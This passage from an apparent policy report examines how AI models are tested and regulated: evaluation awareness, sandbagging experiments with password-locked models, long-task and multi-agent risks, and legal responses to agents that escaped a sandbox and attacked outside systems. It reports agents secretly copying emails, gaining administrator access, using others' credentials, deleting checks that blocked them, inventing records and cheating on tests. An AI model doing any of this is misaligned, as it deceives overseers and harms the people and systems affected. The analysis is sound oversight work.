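Newer models also tended to gain more from a large budget, so a test with a small fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish a curve of scores at each budget. Officials could then see what a model can do for an amateur with $50 and for a criminal group with $50,000.

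Repeated attempts also raise scores more when models are told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 points without it. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test without feedback may understate the danger.

Better software around a model can also raise its score. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote such software, called scaffolds, for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and its score on puzzles about other people's beliefs and goals rose in all 72 runs. The gains shrink as the model being helped gets stronger.

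Several small shortfalls can combine into a large one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives the example of a test that falls short in nine ways, each of which leaves the model with 90 percent of its ability. Together they leave 0.9^9, or about 39 percent. This assumes the nine shortfalls are independent, which the paper describes as a simplification.

Finding the best prompts, tools and budget takes time that outside testers rarely have. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

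### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EvalDetectBench* by asking 12 models to tell apart 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

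These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The scores could also be too low if a model answered dishonestly to hide its ability, which nobody checked. Details of the method affect the scores too. For example, every model judged transcripts from Claude models to be more realistic than those from GPT or Gemini.

A model can notice a test without mentioning it, so searching its chain of thought for the word "test" will miss many cases. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but revealed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for the previous model were 72 and 11 percent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple program could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better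 than chance by reading a model's internal activations, and that this held for each of six models.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models at OpenAI respected warnings they came across while working, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that models behave better in tests.

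The models seem to have misunderstood the test's purpose. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as a trap. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and the sample of six models was small.

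Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 appears to react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave the model a task that offered an easy way to cheat. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark, the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher spent a couple of days on this work, tested one task, and calls the work very tentative.

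Other results on how test awareness affects behavior are also mixed. When Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress its awareness of tests, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on several openly available models. A regulator therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because even the direction of the correction depends on the model and the test.

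Developers could measure the effect for each model, but they don't always publish it. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. The objection is reasonable, since officials can't tell from the 43 percent alone whether to trust the test more or less.

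Sometimes evaluators should decline to give a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Regulators should make it easy for evaluators to decline, and shouldn't count a declined assessment as a pass.

### Making tests more realistic

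Testers can try to keep a model from recognising a test by making it resemble real work. OpenAI builds some tests from anonymised real conversations, but Infobae reports that a model may still notice it is being tested if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. Newer models may also recognise a test that earlier ones did not, so testers have to keep rebuilding it.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The UK institute gave agents internet access in its July 2026 hacking tests because a real attacker would have it, and some agents used it against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and by October it could resume most of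 its testing. Those controls may make it easier for agents to recognise that they are being tested, but they still seem worthwhile.

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests that developers remove descriptions of specific tests from training data. The proposal rests mostly on intuition so far. But it would ease a conflict for regulators, who want companies to publish their testing methods without the next model learning from them.

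Auditors could also watch models in ordinary use. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples don't help anyone anticipate problems before they happen. Both are right. A regulator needs samples of real use to measure how common a known fault is, and tests that can reveal faults that haven't yet hurt anybody.

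### Models that hold back

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this to avoid restrictions, or because a developer trained it to look harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on whether testers would notice. One team prepared five versions of a Llama model. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which models were sandbagging.

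The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two actual sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

The researchers had more success at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove a model was sandbagging. But a regulator who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why it did badly at first, and can ask for its score after training.

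This remedy may work less well on a model that holds back for reasons of its own. The experiment used one kind of model with an artificial password. Training that model on examples from other tests didn't work. Testers also need at least one correct answer to train on, and they may not have one for the most dangerous tasks.

Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss sometimes look for scores below chance. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, so a patient who gets only 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small models told to do badly. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer, so their scores didn't reveal that they were underperforming on purpose.

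### Longer tasks, groups of agents and different settings

Most tests are much shorter than the work that companies now give to agents. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step. It would do something harmful in about 0.1 percent of 20-step tests, and there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing no harmful actions in 1,000 such tests. In a job with 5,000 steps, the same agent would have about a 22 percent chance of doing something harmful.

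Long jobs also create situations that don't arise in short tests. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent wrote them after a reset of its context, the text a model has available while it works, and a short test may never reach that point.

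OpenAI has also described pausing the internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents. Its engineers turned the failures into tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. Improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. This is good evidence that tests based on real failures can predict behaviour, but developers can only build such tests after the first failures have happened.

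A rare event is more likely to occur when many agents run at once. If an agent working alone has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, 1,000 test runs could easily pass without an escape. If 1,200 agents work at the same time, as on the message board in the Hugging Face breach, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one finds a way out. If the agents can communicate, that one can tell the others how to do it. Testers should run agents in groups as large as those the company uses, in an environment where the agents could realistically find a way to share information.

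The way testers set up a task can also affect how safe a model seems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the scaffold and the format of the questions changed the results of safety tests. It predicts, but does not test, that multiple-choice tests will also misjudge the risk from dangerous knowledge. Officials should be especially careful with filters, because a hacking test without them shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, not what a customer could do with the product.

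### Tests that models have outgrown

When a model completes every task in a test, its score shows only the minimum it is capable of. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to get through both of the UK institute's simulated computer networks, according to McFadyen and colleagues. A later model that was twice as good at hacking could not score higher on them. Testers can write harder tasks, but they then have to run older models on those tasks to see how much has changed.

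Tests of behaviour can also become less reliable as models improve. On a benchmark peralice helped build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring program, and the researcher's impression is that it exploits such weaknesses about as often as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 may have become better at spotting traps without becoming much more honest.

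OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still gives fixed tests a role, alongside monitoring and AI auditors that search for faults. Fixed tests take few resources to run, and they help developers compare models and notice when a new version brings back an old problem. For these purposes, it matters less whether the score matches how often the problem occurs in real use.

### Showing an ability and ruling one out

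If a model breaks into a test server even once in 1,000 attempts, it can break into that server. To show that a model *can't* do something, testers have to argue that nobody else would succeed with better tools, more money or a cleverer prompt. Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities wouldn't show that it *won't* do something it is able to do.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would weaken it |
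|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | One success that others can repeat | Leaked answers, human help or a scoring error |
| The model can't do this | Failure despite large budgets, good tools, expert help and extra training | Scores that are still rising; signs of holding back |
| The model won't do this | Very low rates in varied tests and in monitored real use | Recognition of the tests; situations that nobody sampled |
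| Safeguards stop people from misusing the model | Skilled attackers fail despite plenty of time | A new method of attack |

Anthropic's biology trial of Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it is to rule out an ability. According to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams of experts used the model on research problems, and graders estimated that their work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model was still below its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision.

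A trial like this is much better evidence than a quiz because it includes the human help that a real group would have. As with OpenAI's limit for Astra, though, the company should have published the deciding score beforehand. It should also have set that score somewhat below the dangerous level, since better elicitation could always raise the result.

### How evaluators judge their own methods

Evaluators often openly acknowledge the limits of their work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Reuel, the Stanford researcher, said people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching or controlling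 them.

But Mallen also said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said it is hard to tell whether the tests are sufficient, but he counts their results among the industry's best evidence on safety.

Imperfect tests have also led to fixes. A US government team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. The UK institute's testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules. For the next generation of models, they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, according to the UK government. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

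OpenAI's AI auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user, Infobae reports. These audits don't show how often models do this in real use, because the auditors go looking for it. But engineers can fix a fault without knowing exactly how common it is.

Reuel's criticism and Stosz's defence are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. A test that catches half of a model's faults is very useful to an engineer looking for faults to repair, but much less useful to an official who has to decide whether any serious ones remain.

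### What to conclude from a pass, a fail or a disputed result

The value of a pass depends on how often the test catches dangerous models. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous tendency and harmless models always pass. If the test catches 60 percent of the dangerous models, a model that passes still has about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous (0.08 ÷ 0.88). If the test catches 95 percent, the chance is about 1 percent. Testers can estimate the catch rate by first planting the tendency in some models, as Taylor and colleagues did, and regulators should ask for that estimate.

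Officials can then conclude that one version of a model, with particular tools and settings, probably fails less often than a stated limit in situations like those in the test. This may be enough to approve a limited release with monitoring, but it isn't a good reason to stop the monitoring.

A fail is usually more informative than a pass. If a model completes a dangerous task and nobody finds a leaked answer or a scoring error, officials should accept that it has the ability. A fail on a behavioural test shows that the model sometimes shows the unwanted behaviour, which is a reason to investigate before release. The rate may be lower in real use, as it was for the OpenAI models that ignored warnings.

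Companies shouldn't be able to overturn a failed result just by rerunning the test. A model with a 60 percent chance of passing a test has a 99 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. After a company repairs a model, the retest should use new scenarios, because engineers may have taught the model to pass the old ones without changing much else.

Results can also be open to dispute, as with METR's recent study of AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up this work by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, which Mowshowitz thinks was wrong. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

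Others doubt the estimate itself. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works for OpenAI, reports objections that the study lacked rigour, largely because Anthropic removed so much data from the public version. Another objection is that Anthropic's progress may come mainly from its fast-growing spending on computing power.

A regulator can wait before choosing a side. The EU's AI Office could seek the missing data by demanding the full study. A second team could reanalyse the same records to investigate whether the progress comes from AI or from more computing power. No further measurement will settle whether an acceleration of 1.9 times is too much, because that is a judgement about risk. Until officials have the data, they could ask Anthropic which precautions it would take if the true figure were three times, and how many of them it could take now.

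## Penalties, whistleblowers and orders to stop

Regulators will often hear of a problem only if an employee speaks up. They then have to get the company to fix it, and can fine the company, sue it or order it to stop.

### Which employees SB 53 protects

Suppose someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 had wanted to warn the state before the Hugging Face breach. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California law offers whistleblowers two kinds of protection.

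Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency or a manager, and the company may not retaliate. An engineer could report that the company had failed to file an incident report, misled the public about catastrophic risk or broken its own safety framework. The engineer needs only "reasonable cause to believe" this, so a reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection.

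When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That could mean most people who work on safety or security, or only one small team, and a court may have to decide which. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), they can report the danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee who can investigate. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect going public, even when the danger is imminent.

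The OpenAI employee would have struggled to show that agents leaving notes in a package store might kill 50 people. The employee could more easily have argued that the company was breaking its safety framework, if the framework contained a specific commitment. A vague framework therefore hinders whistleblowers as well as the Attorney General.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must send the employee monthly updates and tell its officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly, excluding any whom a report accuses. This should stop a middle manager from suppressing a warning. But LawAI points out that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to identify the sender, which would be easy if only five people knew about the problem.

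An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company then bears much of the burden of proof. According to the text on FindLaw, a court can grant an injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and an appeal doesn't suspend it. Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 provides for attorney's fees but doesn't spell out back pay or damages. LawAI thinks whistleblowers would be entitled to damages, so a court may have to settle this question too. The state can also fine the company, but only up to $10,000.

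### Contractors, evaluators and the EU's anonymous inbox

SB 53's protections do not cover contractors, consultants or outside auditors. This is a large gap, because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and test them for dangerous abilities. Legislators had considered protecting contractors. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as protecting both employees and contractors, but by September the committee mentioned only employees.

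The expert report that Governor Newsom released in November 2026 recommends protecting contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Including former employees is sensible, since people often speak more freely after they leave. A developer can't fire the staff of an outside evaluator such as METR, but it can end their access, so a rule against retaliation would have to cover that too.

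The EU's AI Office has set up an anonymous inbox for reports of AI Act violations. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a model's provider can use it, in any EU language. The Office can ask follow-up questions through the inbox without learning who is answering, which helps because anonymous tips often leave out details that investigators need. The Office's other complaint channels require people to identify themselves.

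A contractor in San Francisco could apparently use the EU inbox despite having no protection under SB 53. Even an employee covered by SB 53 might have to rely mainly on anonymity for protection when using the inbox, because the law doesn't list foreign regulators among the authorities that covered employees can tell about a catastrophic risk.

### What a maximum fine means to a large company

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Status |
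|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| California, retaliation against a whistleblower | $10,000 per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | In force |
| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | $1 million per violation per day | Not law |

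The SB 53 figure comes from National Law Review, and the New York figure for a first violation comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither New York's law nor Illinois's is in force yet, so their penalties are untested as deterrents.

A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, about every 13 minutes, and $10,000 about every eight seconds. Its maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be $1.2 billion, 1,200 times the SB 53 maximum.

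Suppose the company could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model two weeks early and skipping some of the tests its framework promises. If it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, one SB 53 violation carries an expected fine of at most $500,000. California would need to prove 200 separate violations for the expected fine to equal the gain. With the maximum European fine, a one in 12 chance of having to pay would be enough to cancel the gain.

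Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, but Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 was only about 1 percent. Companies also have other reasons to obey, including their reputation and the risk that admitting a violation will help someone else sue them. SB 53's fines probably work best against failures that are easy to avoid, such as a missing report, and worst when a company has a lot to gain from a launch.

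How a law counts violations can matter more than the size of each fine. A company that files an incident report 90 days late has probably committed one violation of SB 53. Under the federal draft described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the same delay could cost $90 million because the fine is daily. A daily fine gives the company a reason to correct the problem even after missing the deadline.

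### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The choice of older laws is understandable, since another state office had already said that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. To prove deception, the state has to show that these statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that any customer believed them and lost money.

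If OpenAI told the public that it monitored its research as closely as its released products, its admission that it didn't monitor this test that closely would be strong evidence of deception. The admission would prove much less if OpenAI's promises covered only released products.

A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California wants the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. The state will also have to show that OpenAI's conduct interfered substantially and unreasonably with the public's rights.

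The public nuisance claim looks like the harder one to prove. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint, but that paint was on the walls of very many homes, and OpenAI's agents are known to have broken into a much smaller number of organisations. The state argues that any computer connected to the internet could be broken into next. OpenAI could reply that a risk to everyone does not mean everyone has already been injured, and that somebody has to test whether models can hack.

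California also has to address whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. It argues in part that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which is reasonable evidence that the company knew of the danger in general. A better test is whether OpenAI knew that this particular sandbox was leaking, and the security alerts from June and July seem much more relevant to that.

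The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it acquired unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 or so alleged losses of control as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named as defendants would together owe about $400,000. The court could instead count misleading statements, or the people who saw them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

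A court order could therefore matter more than the penalties. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, the state wants OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. A judge could turn this demand into specific duties, such as monitoring every hacking test live and keeping the test machines off the internet. The judge would probably need an independent expert to check that OpenAI complied.

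OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out, and also points to steps it has taken since July. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that these include a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments and significantly more investment in stopping misbehaviour quickly.

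These repairs could persuade a judge that OpenAI needs less supervision, but they don't settle whether it broke the law before July. The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI has cooperated. California says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

A private lawsuit partly addresses the complaint about singling out. Four days before California sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. They want an injunction, not damages. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs must show that the unfair practice cost them money or property.

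A final judgment on California's claims could take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models and probably the sandbox.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is looking into some of the same conduct. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). About two weeks later, it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

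The demands run to more than 50 pages each and also cover marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Officials could use these materials to compare a company's safety claims with its internal records. For example, if a brochure told business customers that agents ran in an isolated environment, officials could check whether engineers knew at the time that the environment had a route to the internet.

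The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. General fear of advanced AI wouldn't be enough to meet either test.

The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit the FTC's usual work well, because its direct victim was a company. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case that fits much better. In September OpenAI said its agents had sent data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Those users couldn't have protected themselves, because they didn't know about the experiment.

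The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. Instead, it obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012. In 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year, for violating that order. An order against an AI company might therefore look mild at first but lead to large penalties if the company violates it.

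Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC hasn't said whether it has found any violations. The investigation could still lead companies to make their safety claims more accurate, or to make fewer of them. SB 53 limits how far large developers can cut back on these claims, because it requires them to publish a framework.

### Orders to restrict or shut down a model

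Fines and lawsuits mostly come after the harm. The EU can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thinks that having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine. If the company with $40 billion in revenue earned a quarter of it in the EU, a one-month ban on all its sales there would cost it about $830 million in revenue.

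On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California published a proposal to let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. CalMatters reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Legislators can propose bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

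If officials could order a stop only after a company had refused to act, they could not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't know about it. It might be better to let them issue the order when an agent is acting against outside systems and the company can't show within an hour that it has stopped the agent. The law should also specify what has to stop. Halting one test does a company little harm, but switching off a model that hospitals use could hurt patients. Officials could first stop the agents involved, then cut their internet access, and shut down the whole model only if that failed.

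Officials would have to decide quickly on incomplete information, and even a good test for emergencies would lead to many mistaken shutdowns if emergencies were rare. Suppose California received 1,000 alerts a year and five were real emergencies. If officials recognised all five but wrongly ordered a shutdown in 1 percent of the other cases, about ten of their 15 shutdowns would be mistakes. Officials would also need to know whose agents were responsible, which took about a week to establish after Hugging Face shut its attackers out.

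The expert report recommends that developers of large systems show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. A drill should measure how long this takes and whether anything keeps running. If a company has 50,000 agents and its procedure stops 99.9 percent of them, 50 are still running. The controls also have to be out of the agents' reach, since agents have already gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Shutting down the computers that run a model isn't always enough, because a program that an agent installed elsewhere may keep running without the model.

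A company should be able to appeal an order to stop, but the order would be useless if it took effect only after the appeal. American aviation has a workable compromise. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate board to review whether there was an emergency, and the board must decide within five days.

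A shutdown order may not reach every copy of a model. Companies often serve their models through several cloud providers, so any shutdown drill would need to include those providers. A developer can't control stolen copies of its model or copies that the public has downloaded. California might also struggle to enforce an order against a company whose offices and computers are all in another state. A shutdown power is therefore most useful against a well-known company that holds the only copies of its model.

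The Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June on national security grounds, without relying on a published test for when a model is too dangerous. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have the authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

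### Should companies police themselves?

Companies can act much faster than governments. An engineer who sees an agent misbehaving can stop it in seconds, without needing legal authority or a hearing. The company's staff also know the system best. Companies can change their own rules as soon as they learn something, whereas legislators may need a year. Heavy penalties could make companies less willing to look for problems or to tell anyone what they find.

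Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, argue in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times that a safer future is one in which many people have access to AI and help society prepare for its risks. They compare this to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws instead of stopping people from driving.

The seat belt comparison better supports regulation. Drivers wear seat belts partly because the police can fine those who don't, and the law required car makers to install the belts. Wide access to AI models also does little about an attack that begins in a company's private test, since the public can't prepare for a model it doesn't know exists.

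Newsom objects that self-policing leaves oversight to the companies that need overseeing. California's complaint similarly accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. But even a company with good intentions can find it hard to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the industry should slow its pace so that safety measures can catch up, according to Keith. If Anthropic alone slowed down, its customers could move to a competitor. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of that pressure. The voluntary White House accord can't do this because it has no penalties.

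Companies should probably be the ones to stop an agent in the first few minutes after a test goes wrong, but they are much less suited to deciding whether they responded quickly enough or whether to resume the test.

### Federal limits on state laws

Most American rules in this area are state laws, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override some of them. Supporters of this effort argue that companies can't sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says such a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Critics reply that a national standard could replace strong state protections with weaker ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject an earlier proposal for broad limits on state AI laws.

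In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the following July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. It also reports that Colorado, which faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

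None of these steps has cancelled SB 53. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He seems to be right about the order itself, because normally only an act of Congress or a valid, conflicting federal rule can override a state law. The Justice Department has since merged its AI task force into a larger one, whose stated focus is criminals, fraudsters and foreign states that misuse AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

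The White House's March 2026 plan for Congress might not block California's lawsuit. According to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), the plan would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. California's case relies on general laws, but it also asks a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI could argue that such an order would regulate AI development.

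The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its published text would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. California's proposals to require audits and incident reports within 48 hours would clearly fall within those areas, but it is less clear that a shutdown power would.

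Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their 56 Senate seats will fall short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

Even a bill that preserved stronger state laws could lead to disputes over which laws are stronger. Suppose the federal law required companies to report a narrow set of incidents within 48 hours, while a state required them to report a much wider set within 15 days. The federal law would warn the next target of a serious attack sooner, while the state law would reveal more near misses. Congress could avoid this dispute by requiring each duty to be compared separately. Companies would then have to report the serious incidents by the federal deadline and the rest by the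 state deadline.
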